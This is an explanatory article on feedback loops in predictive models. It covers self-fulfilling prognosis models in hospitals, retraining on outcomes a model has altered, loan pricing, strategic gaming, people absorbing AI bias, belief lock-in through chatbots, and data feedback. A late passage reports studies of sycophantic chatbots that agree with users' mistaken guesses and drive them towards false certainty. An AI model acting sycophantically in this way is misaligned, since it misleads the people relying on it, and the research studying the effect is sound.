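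An earlier preprint of the paper shows that, for a model with a single yes-or-no feature, the AUC is the average of sensitivity (here, the share of survivors whom the model put in the better group) and specificity (the share of deaths that it put in the worse group). Before the change, both were 60 out of 100, so the AUC was 0.60. Afterwards, they were 60 out of 80 and 80 out of 120, so the AUC was 0.71. The model now separates survivors from deaths better because the centre stopped treating patients who already had the worse outlook.

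Real scores have similar uses. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point to the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, expecting that treatment would be futile.

The paper's definitions compare the old treatment policy, π₀, with the policy based on the model, πf. A model is self-fulfilling if AUC(πf) ≥ AUC(π₀). It is harmful to a group if that group's expected outcome is worse under πf than under π₀. "Self-fulfilling" has a narrower meaning here than in Merton's work. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but survival fell to 20%, even as the model's ranking of patients became more accurate.

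Under πf, doctors treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The model is always self-fulfilling if treatment makes that outcome more likely in every group, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes it less likely in every group. The policy does harm when it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits or gives treatment to a group that treatment hurts. A model is therefore both harmful and self-fulfilling if a hospital that used to treat everyone now uses the model to reserve treatment for patients with a good outlook, and turns away people whom treatment would have helped. None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on past data, so high accuracy does not protect patients from harm.

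| What the model predicts, and whom doctors now treat | Earlier practice | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome; they treat patients likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| A good outcome; they treat patients likely to have it | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; they treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| A bad outcome; they treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

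The table's results follow from treatment changing for only one of the two groups. A rising AUC means the gap between the groups has widened, so either the group with the better outlook improved or the other group got worse. Earlier practice determines which group's treatment changed.

The last row covers the ordinary use of a warning system. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients have heart attacks, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a drug that halves its risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks, but the AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' heart attack rates are now closer. A hospital that monitors only the AUC might withdraw the model even though its predictions helped prevent heart attacks.

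Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how much acting on a model's alerts can distort its measured performance. Their model never changed, but doctors acted on its alerts and prevented some of the events it predicted. When the probability of treatment had risen by 0.16, measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured share of correct alerts by about 65%. Their correction adds the prevented events back in. If 30 of 100 flagged patients have the event and treatment prevented it in another 20, the correction counts 50 correct alerts. To use it, a hospital has to know how well the treatment works, which it can estimate from its records only if they include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

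It can be hard to tell a helpful model from a bad one. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* cites an outside evaluation of a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of hospital software. The AUC was 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that results like this may partly reflect warnings that prevented the predicted outcome. The model may also have been worse than advertised, and the AUC doesn't show which explanation is correct.

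The theorems apply to a deliberately simple setting in which the model has one binary feature, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. Real models use many features, and most hospitals already treat some patients and not others. A new model can then change the care of several groups at once, and benefits to one group may hide harm to another. Hospitals therefore can't use the table to certify a real deployment, and van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend it only for judging a model after a hospital has adopted it without proper testing. But their warning about the AUC doesn't depend on the simple setting. In their numerical experiments, harmful models gained more than 0.1 in AUC without extreme treatment effects.

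Their definition of harm is also based only on the predicted outcome. If radiotherapy extended a patient's life by a few weeks but caused severe side effects, withdrawing it could be the right decision even though survival fell.

### Why a useful model loses its calibration

A model is calibrated if its predicted percentages match the actual rates. For example, 40% of the patients given a 40% chance of survival should survive. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it can stay high even when the percentages are badly wrong.

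Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that was calibrated before deployment and stays calibrated afterwards has changed nothing about the outcome. For a group with feature x, the change in the probability of the outcome is

[πf(x) − π₀(x)] × [p(Y₁ = 1 | x) − p(Y₀ = 1 | x)]

The first bracket is the change in treatment, and the second is the effect of treatment, where Y₁ is the outcome with treatment and Y₀ is the outcome without it. For fast-growing tumours in the example, the product is −1 × 0.20, a drop of 20 percentage points. If the same percentages are right before and after, the product must be zero, so either doctors treated the group as before or the treatment made no difference.

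Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a model could help doctors identify patients who get no benefit from a burdensome treatment. Stopping the treatment would spare those patients the side effects without changing their survival or the model's calibration.

Calibration is still more informative than the AUC here, because the direction of the error matters. The radiotherapy patients did worse than predicted, and the heart patients did better. If the model was initially calibrated and nothing else has changed, the first pattern means harm and the second means benefit. But hospitals change all the time, so a simple before-and-after comparison is weak evidence.

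The centre's mistake was to predict who would live longest instead of who would live longer with radiotherapy than without it. Van Amsterdam et al. and Balcarcel et al. both recommend models that predict a patient's outcome under each possible treatment. For fast-growing tumours, such a model would predict 40% survival with radiotherapy and 20% without. But a centre that has always treated everyone has no untreated patients to learn from, so it would need data from a trial or another hospital.

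### Retraining on patients whom the model helped

Suppose a ward's model predicts a 50% risk of death for each of 100 patients, and the ward gives them extra care that saves 20 of the 50 who would have died. The records show 30 deaths, so a model retrained on them predicts a 30% risk. If the ward gives extra care only when the predicted risk is above 40%, the next 100 such patients don't get it, and 50 die. After another retraining on the latest records, the model predicts 50% again and the extra care resumes. The records are accurate each time, but they show outcomes under the care that the previous model's predictions prompted. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, trace the miscalibration to the old score's influence on the outcomes used to build the new one.

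In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the problem with records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. According to the study's 2022 preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, they divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death in one period, and simulated its use in the next by changing some correctly predicted deaths to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records.

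Even when warnings saved only 5% of the patients whose deaths the model correctly predicted, retraining the model once made it considerably worse. With the alarm set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27, so false alarms rose from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors. The AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74. Performance levelled off after two or three rounds of retraining, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk.

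In these runs, the researchers also simulated neglect by relabeling as deaths 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly predicted would survive, to represent staff paying them less attention. Among 1,000 patients with 100 deaths, the 5% setting would prevent four or five deaths, and the neglect would add about four. The two changes therefore altered roughly equal numbers of records, and the neglect may account for much of the headline losses. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining can also impair a model without the simulated neglect.

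A successful model can also spoil the data for a different model built later. In another simulation, doctors used a model to prevent kidney injury, which sometimes leads to death. Of 1,074 deaths in the records, 404 followed a kidney injury. When doctors prevented half of the injuries the model correctly predicted, 185 of those deaths disappeared from the data. A new model trained to predict death then had a specificity of 0.54, compared with 0.63 on the original records. Its AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges hospitals to start tracking which patients received care that was influenced by a prediction.

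Retraining can also entrench a model's mistakes. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) considers a model that wrongly predicts death for a patient who would have survived. Doctors switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the next model learns that such patients die. The researchers simulated this with 31,269 intensive care records, starting with a model that raised a false alarm for 20% of survivors. When doctors always trusted the model, the false alarm rate kept rising over 50 updates.

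The AUC stayed stable because the wrong labels raised the predicted risks but left patients in roughly the same order. In a run over two decades of data, updating the model every year worked much better than never updating it when there was no feedback, but worse when there was.

Their follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), defines error amplification as deterioration caused by updating a model on data that its own errors have corrupted. The definition excludes cases where a correct warning prevented a death, which need different remedies. Larger neural networks deteriorated faster when false alarms were common, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. A hospital might not notice the deterioration, since a model tested against corrupted labels can appear to improve. A silent trial can't reveal the problem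 either, because doctors don't see the model's predictions and so can't act on them.

Most of these experiments assume that every patient with a false alarm dies. Vaid and colleagues call this kind of assumption unrealistic, and in the 2020 simulations the effect was much smaller when doctors were more sceptical. The results show how the loop works and roughly how bad it could get, but they do not predict what would happen on a real ward.

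The best evidence from a real ward is a poster by Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*. It studies CHARTwatch, a model that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act on those they agreed with. The researchers then simulated retraining. In the setting closest to what they had observed, alerts prevented about 10% of the predicted outcomes and each retraining changed the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time.

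That is a much smaller loss than Vaid and colleagues found at 5%. The neglect in their simulation and the different patients and models may each explain part of the difference. For a hospital like St. Michael's, one retraining looks fairly safe, but routine retraining over many years does not.

### The price of a loan

The florist's loan is an example of the same loop in lending. Fybish and Susnjak call this loop a classic self-fulfilling prophecy, because a higher interest rate makes default more likely.

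A lender that predicts a default probability of d must charge an interest rate of d/(1 − d) to break even. Suppose 8% of taxi drivers default at any interest rate below 20%, but 20% default at higher rates, because the payments then exceed what they earn in a slow month. A lender that predicts 8% charges 8.7%, and 8% of its drivers default. A lender that starts by predicting 20% charges 25%, and 20% default.

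Both lenders break even, both models are perfectly calibrated, and retraining changes neither model. But the second lender's customers pay almost three times as much interest and default two and a half times as often. The second lender's error is self-confirming because it assumes taxi drivers have a 20% risk of default at any interest rate, and it won't find out otherwise unless it tries a lower one.

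For some groups, the loop never settles on an interest rate. Suppose that 86% of the florists from the earlier example would repay at 10% interest and 80% at 20%, with repayment falling another six points for every further ten-point increase in the rate. The lender predicts 14% defaults and charges 16%. It then sees 18% defaults and charges 22%, sees 21% and charges 27%, and so on. No rate is high enough to cover the defaults that occur at that rate. Even the best one, about 27%, loses nearly four cents on every dollar lent, so the lender eventually stops lending to florists.

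These numbers are invented, and Fybish and Susnjak also use loan pricing only as an illustration, without measuring the effect. A lender would struggle to measure how its rates affect defaults from its own records. Borrowers who pay high rates would default more often even if the rate had no effect on them, because lenders charge more to people they already consider risky. High rates also drive away careful borrowers who can get a better offer elsewhere. To isolate the effect of the rate, the lender would have to offer different rates at random to similar borrowers.

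## When people adapt to the model

A taxi driver can default because the payments are too high without knowing that a model set the interest rate. But many people know or suspect that a model is scoring them, and they change their behavior. Others pick up a model's errors without noticing. In both cases, the next model is trained on data from people the previous model has influenced.

### Gaming a feature or becoming a better borrower

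Strategic classification is the study of how people alter their features to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game in which a lender, for example, publishes a rule and each applicant then decides whether to change their features. An applicant with features x picks the new features x′ that maximise f(x′) − c(x, x′), where f(x′) is the value of the resulting decision and c(x, x′) is the cost of the change.

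Suppose a loan is worth $500 to every applicant, and people with a credit score above 700 are good risks. Anyone can add points for $10 each by opening credit lines they don't need. If the lender approves everyone above 700, people who start above 650 will pay for the missing points. The lender can respond by raising the cutoff to 750. Now only people who start above 700 can reach the cutoff for less than $500, so the lender's decisions are correct again, but good borrowers between 700 and 750 are spending up to $500 each on useless credit lines.

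Points may also cost some people more than others. Someone who has to pay $20 per point will buy at most 25 points to get a loan, so the lender refuses good borrowers in that position who start between 700 and 725. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2019) analyses this inequality.

Other changes make the applicant a better risk. Suppose applicants with at least $5,000 in savings repay 95% of the time and everyone else repays 85% of the time, so the lender announces that it will lend only to people with $5,000. A hundred applicants who had less now reach that amount. If savings help borrowers get through a bad month, the new savers will repay about as often as the old ones. But if savings are only a sign of a careful person, and the new savers borrowed the money from relatives for a week, they will still repay 85% of the time. If there are also 100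 old savers, the repayment rate among people with $5,000 falls to 90%. That is just below the lender's break-even point at 10% interest, so after retraining its model, the lender refuses the careful savers too.

The lender can't tell from past data which of these will happen, because a cause of repayment and a mere sign of it predict repayment equally well until people start changing them. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) prove in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. To design a rule that only resists gaming, the designer mainly needs to know how hard it is for people to change each feature. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested such rules in a large field experiment in Kenya, described in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Rules that took the difficulty of manipulation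 into account outperformed standard ones, even when people knew exactly how the rules worked.

### Classifications that change the people in them

In *The Looping Effects of Human Kinds* (1995), the philosopher Ian Hacking argued more broadly that people change in response to being classified, and that experts then have to revise the classification to fit the changed people. He later called such categories interactive kinds and contrasted them with indifferent kinds such as quarks, which behave the same whatever physicists call them.

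Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality disorder. As he tells it in the essay *Making Up People* (2006), a few psychiatrists began to diagnose the condition around 1970, and more and more unhappy people began to show its symptoms. The first patients had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists came to regard having many personalities as a standard symptom. Hacking did not think these patients were faking. The diagnosis gave them a way to understand and express their distress, and their therapists expected certain symptoms.

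The patients Hacking described were not trying to beat a cutoff, unlike an applicant who buys credit points. They did not even need to understand the category to be affected by it, because a diagnosis also changes how families, schools and clinics treat someone. As a result, the people a label describes can change while the label stays the same. A model that perfectly recognised the patients of 1972 would have been out of date by 1982. Retraining would have brought it up to date, but its new diagnoses would then have influenced the next patients.

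Philosophers disagree about what follows from this. Rachel Cooper argues in *Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds* (2004) that human categories can be natural kinds, as real as those in biology, despite such feedback. The feedback is also hard to measure. A rise in diagnoses could mean that patients changed, doctors looked harder or the criteria became looser, and case histories can't show how much each contributed.

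### Do recommenders change what people like?

A recommender can change what people click on without changing their tastes, by changing what they see. To find out whether tastes have shifted, researchers have to ask people or observe them when the recommender isn't choosing what they see.

Small shifts in people's ratings are easy to produce in the laboratory. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues showed people artificially high or low predicted ratings before asking for their own, which moved towards the false predictions. If a service retrained on such ratings, they would appear to confirm its predictions.

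The evidence on political attitudes is mixed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days before the 2024 US election. Changing how much hostile partisan content they saw changed their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. But Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned more than 20,000 Facebook users and a similar number of Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual algorithmic one for three months. They found no significant effect on polarisation.

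Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) gave automated YouTube accounts the viewing histories of real users, then had some of the accounts follow only the site's recommendations. Those accounts watched less partisan material than the real users did, especially when the user had watched a lot of it. This suggests that people's own choices did more than the algorithm to keep them on partisan videos.

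*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) lists many more studies on each side and notes that systematic reviews have not yet reached a definite conclusion. Most of the experiments lasted days or months and changed the feeds of a small share of users, so they can't rule out slow changes in taste shared by a whole population.

### Learning a model's bias

The clearest evidence that people absorb a model's errors comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. In the main experiment, 50 people saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were sadder, but the participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

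Glickman and Sharot then trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers, and it chose "more sad" for 65% of new groups. The network amplified the bias because the participants' answers were right only 63% of the time, and when an image provides little information about the right label, a network is most often correct if it chooses the more common one. To check this, the researchers trained the network on accurate labels with 3% of them switched towards "sad", and it showed a bias of 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random labels of which 53% were "sad", it classified every group as sad.

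Next, 50 new people did the task alone and showed almost no bias, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then did 300 more trials, in which they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could change their own. The share of "more sad" among their initial answers rose from 51% in the first block to 61% in the last. They gave these answers before seeing the network's answer on each trial, so they had learned its bias rather than copied its choices.

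Another 50 participants did the same task with answers from other people instead of the network, and their bias did not grow significantly. Part of the difference arose because the human partners were less biased than the network. The rest came from what participants believed about their partner. "More sad" answers rose only to 55% when Glickman and Sharot told people that the network was another person, and also reached 55% when they presented human answers as an AI's.

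In a second task, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, working in turn with three algorithms. One algorithm overstated the percentage by about 25 points. After working with it, participants overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 at the start. Their overestimate was small relative to the algorithm's, though it reached 5 points in a follow-up where 50 people used only that algorithm. An accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two had influenced them equally.

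The third task used Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. When Glickman and Sharot asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants looked at six faces of different races and genders and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38% afterwards. In a control group that saw abstract patterns, the share barely changed.

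These experiments are well controlled, but they cover only one pass through the loop. Nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had biased, so the experiments don't show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. The original participants also lost most of their bias with practice, answering "more sad" 57% of the time in the first block and 52% in the rest. A network trained only on their later answers would have had less bias to amplify. Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the learned bias lasts.

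Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, had already found in three experiments that people who worked with a biased AI on a simulated medical diagnosis task kept making its errors after it was gone. The task was one that people did well without help, and the AI's mistakes were easy to see. A follow-up, *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, reports that a warning reduced how much of the bias people acquired. It also cites a case study of clinicians whose decisions changed after repeated exposure to a model's predictions, apparently because they had intuitively worked out its criteria.

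Similar effects appear in tasks closer to real decisions. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose between equally qualified job applicants. Without AI advice, participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates. With advice from a moderately biased AI, they favored whichever group it favored. When the bias was severe, their choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations. This result suggests that human review, which employers often present as a safeguard against biased hiring software, offers weak protection.

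Because influence can work in either direction, a good model can also reduce human bias. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* reports that an AI's suggestions could reverse people's stereotypes as well as strengthen them. *Beyond Isolation* (2025) cites an experiment in which unbiased advice from a disease-screening tool helped users tell common conditions from rare ones.

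### Counting the same evidence twice

People who use a chatbot influence it too, because developers train later versions partly on what users write and prefer. Qiu and colleagues argue that this can lock a whole population into a false belief. Users treat the chatbot's answers as an independent source, and developers treat users' preferences the same way, even though each partly reflects the other.

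Their mathematical model has N − 1 users and one language model, all estimating an unknown number μ, such as the true effect of a drug. At every step, each user takes a noisy measurement of μ. A user's private belief is the average of their own measurements. Their aggregate belief combines this average with the language model's estimate, which is itself formed from the users' aggregate beliefs. Each source is weighted by its confidence multiplied by a trust level. The trust level is λ₁ when the language model uses a user's belief and λ₂ when a user uses the language model's estimate. A trust level of 1 means treating the other's confidence as equal to one's own.

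Suppose the language model gives a piece of evidence weight 1. Each user takes it in with weight λ₂ and reports it back as part of their own belief, and the model gives each report weight λ₁. With N − 1 users, the evidence returns with total weight (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, although nobody has measured anything new. The returning weight shrinks with every round trip if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1.

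It follows that a user's aggregate belief converges to μ with probability 0 if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, and with probability 1 otherwise. Private beliefs converge to μ in both cases, because averaging enough measurements removes the noise. (The theorem's published statement uses the symbol for the private average, but its proof is about the aggregate belief.) Each user in a locked-in population therefore has the evidence that would correct the error, but gives it almost no weight. Qiu and colleagues also prove a version in which trust differs between users and changes slowly over time.

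With 100 users, lock-in requires only that both trust levels exceed 0.1. If both are 0.11, the weight of old evidence grows by 21% on every round trip and reaches nearly 14,000 times its original value after 50 trips. The earliest measurements therefore determine what everyone ends up believing, which is a form of path dependence.

The theorem shows that the final belief is wrong but does not give the size of the error, which can be small. If only the users take measurements and their errors are independent, the equations imply that 100 users with trust levels of 0.11 typically miss μ by about 2% of the error in a single measurement. Even with full trust on both sides, they miss by only about 10%, because the group has locked in an average of many people's first measurements. The loop does more harm when the early measurements share an error, or when μ changes later, since the group has stopped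 learning by then.

The threshold also depends on the language model giving its users more total weight as their number grows. If the users' combined weight is fixed at 1, so that λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), lock-in occurs only when λ₂ is above 1, meaning that people trust the language model more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group gets larger. They also mention that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from human data could prevent lock-in.

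Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 users with the language model GPT-4.1-Nano to see whether something similar happens with beliefs expressed in words. Each user held an opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the users consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising all of their opinions. After 200 rounds, diversity of opinion had collapsed on all four topics. The group ended up near one extreme or the other, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result held across eight runs.

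The mathematical model doesn't predict those extremes, since averaging should leave a divided group somewhere in the middle. They must have another cause, perhaps the tendency of language models to favour popular opinions, which Qiu and colleagues mention. The simulation also gave the users no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for people here. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that people change their beliefs less than language models do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) paired each human participant with a language model that received the same information and a profile of that person, and also found that the models did not imitate the participants well. Lock-in among AI agents may still be a problem in itself. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics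 of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) found that a consensus among such agents was far harder to remove than to establish.

### Looking for the loop in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in using WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They extracted concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree of clusters, from narrow topics to broad ones. To measure diversity, they picked random pairs of concepts and found the smallest cluster containing both. If most pairs share a small cluster, people are talking about similar things. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

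The diversity of these concepts fell over the year among GPT-4 users. It rose among GPT-3.5 users, contrary to the hypothesis, but when the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell in both groups.

The researchers then examined the three dates on which the site switched to a newer version of a model. If retraining on human data drives the loop, diversity should start to fall faster at those points. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three, but for one GPT-3.5 update the result depended on how they measured diversity. They also followed the heaviest users individually to check that the drop did not come from a change in who was using the site. In this analysis, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant, and neither was for the main measure.

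Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways, any of which could change what people ask about. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so the argument assumes that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this sort of assumption, because it found stark differences between WildChat users and users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. It also found that individuals' habits change little over time, which makes a change in the mix of users a more plausible explanation for the overall trends. The analysis of individual users, which addresses this possibility, gave the weakest results.

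Later work has tested parts of the loop. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studies chatbots that tend to agree with the user, using a puzzle adapted from the psychologist Peter Wason. People learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and try to discover it. Many guess "even numbers going up by two", when the rule is simply "increasing numbers". A chatbot that offers 8, 10, 12 as another example has agreed with the guess without testing it, and a user who takes the example as independent evidence becomes more confident without getting closer to the answer. In the study, this kind of agreement made people less likely to discover the rule and led them to be overconfident. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational user can become almost certain of a falsehood in this way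 if they believe the chatbot is impartial.

These studies support the assumption that people treat a chatbot's repetition of their own views as evidence for those views. But they examine interactions between a single user and a chatbot that doesn't change, so they don't test whether retraining spreads the error to other users.

Evidence on the diversity of groups is less consistent. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which groups of AI agents revising stories lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced diversity and creativity better. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Shared four-word phrases were about a tenth more common between 2021 and 2025 than in the previous decade, but vocabulary became more varied. Qiu and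 colleagues recommend a randomised experiment by a company that runs a chatbot, which would be much more informative.

### When reliance erodes the skill to correct a model

People can also lose the ability to notice a model's mistakes. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model someone who faces the same kind of task over and over, and who does some of the tasks alone and hands the rest to an AI. The person's skill θ and the share of tasks they delegate p both run from 0 to 1, and they change according to two equations:

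dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²]

In the first equation, practice raises skill and delegation lets it decay, at a rate set by Δ. In the second, θₐ is the AI's skill and κ is how fast habits change. People delegate more when the AI outperforms them and less when it does worse.

If p were fixed, everyone with the same p would end up with the same skill, wherever they started. But when p responds to performance, there are two stable end states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation, and which one a person reaches depends on where they start. For someone exactly as good as the AI, the dividing line is at p = (1 − θₐ)/(1 − θₐ + Δθₐ).

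Suppose two radiologists and the AI they use all have a skill of 0.5, and Δ = 2, the values Huang and Vishnoi use for their illustrations. The dividing line is then at one third of scans delegated. One radiologist starts by delegating 30%, so practice slightly outweighs decay. She becomes better than the AI, delegates less and eventually reaches full skill. The other starts by delegating 37%. His skill slips below the AI's, so he has a reason to delegate more, and he ends up delegating everything. If they had kept delegating 30% and 37%, their skills would have settled at 0.54 and 0.46.

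A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely. If its skill were 0.8, the dividing line would be at 11% or lower for anyone whose skill is 0.8 or less, and both radiologists would end up dependent on it. Huang and Vishnoi also prove that someone who starts out worse than the AI eventually performs worse with it than they would have without it, even if the AI helped at first.

This last result assumes that people who practise without AI eventually become perfect, while the AI never does. If an AI is better than any person could become, delegating everything would give the best performance. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their equations to data, but intend them to show what kinds of behaviour are possible. They report that the two end states persist in several variants, including one where people learn from the AI's work.

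There is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. When doctors worked without the AI, they found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

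Skill loss matters for retraining whenever people supply the corrective labels, though Huang and Vishnoi's loop does not itself involve retraining. Suppose a model misreads 10 of every 100 scans, and a radiologist checks its work. A skilled radiologist catches eight of the errors, so two wrong labels enter the training data, and the model appears to be 92% accurate. After years of relying on the model, the same radiologist catches only three. Seven wrong labels now enter, and the model appears to be 97% accurate, although it still makes 10 errors.

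Asking radiologists to record their own reading before they see the model's is a partial remedy. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports a benefit from this order in an experiment with trainee teachers. But Glickman and Sharot's participants also answered first on every trial, and their answers still drifted towards the network's. Judging first protects people from the advice on the current case, but not from what they learned on earlier ones.

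## When model outputs become training data

In the loops described so far, people or institutions stood between one model and the next, but a model can also supply the next model's training data directly. Suppose a user uploads a picture to a photo service, the service's model tags it "nurse", and the user publishes it with the tag. A year later, the developers of the next model collect tagged photos from the web. Unless the files record each tag's origin, the developers can't tell whether a person or a model chose it, so they train on both alike. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) uses a similar example and calls the arrangement data feedback.

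### Why choosing the likeliest label adds bias

Suppose the web has 1,000 photos of women in hospital clothing, 600 tagged "nurse" and 400 tagged "doctor", and nothing in the pictures shows which is which. A model that always chooses the most likely label tags every photo "nurse". This is the most accurate policy, and it is right 60% of the time. But if users let the model tag 1,000 more such photos, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 60% to 80% of the total. Glickman and Sharot's network amplified a slight bias towards "sad" in much the same way.

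The model could instead choose labels at random in the proportions it learned, tagging 60% of the women as nurses and 40% as doctors, which would keep the dataset at about 60% nurses. But this model would be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so a developer who cares about accuracy will prefer the model that distorts the data.

Choosing the most likely label can also lock in a mistake. Suppose 60% of the women really are nurses, but by chance the first photos the developers collect show more doctors than nurses. The model then tags everyone as a doctor. If it supplies a share s of the new tags and people supply the rest correctly, the share of new tags that say "doctor" is s + 0.4(1 − s). This is more than half whenever s is above one sixth, so the model's own tags then keep the wrong label in the majority.

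Taori and Hashimoto prove a limit on how far such a loop can go. In each round, people add m labelled examples and the model adds k. "Bias" means any statistic a researcher wants to follow, such as the share of women tagged as nurses. A learning algorithm is uniformly faithful with error δ if the bias of its models differs from the bias of their training data by at most δ on average. The model's bias then never moves further from that of the original human labels than

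(m + k)/m × δ

Suppose the training data have drifted by D. The model's labels have then drifted by at most D + δ, and new human labels have not drifted. The new data as a whole are therefore off by at most (D + δ) × k/(m + k). The drift stops growing when this equals D, at D = kδ/m. The model is then off by D + δ, which is the limit above. The model's initial error can at most double if it supplies half of the new labels and can grow at most fivefold if it supplies 80%, but there is no limit if people stop labelling altogether.

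A model whose outputs behave like samples from its training data has a δ close to zero, so δ stays small even when multiplied by five. For the hospital photos, choosing the most likely label gives a δ of 40 percentage points, which is too large for the formula to guarantee anything useful.

Taori and Hashimoto then ran the loop on three tasks, adding new data to the old in every round. In the first task, half of the images showed dogs. After about 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new images, the share of images it classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its accuracy had improved because it had more data. This stability is surprising because the classifier always chose the most likely label. They explain it with distributional generalization, the conjecture that when a network fits its training labels perfectly, its predictions on hard cases tend to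 reproduce the proportions in the training data, as if it were sampling labels.

The second task was to label who is doing what in a photo. For activities that the dataset associates with women, 70% of the people were labeled "female", but the first model predicted "female" for 90%. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95% when it supplied half. Predictions for activities associated with men also became more male, so an average over all activities could have hidden much of the change.

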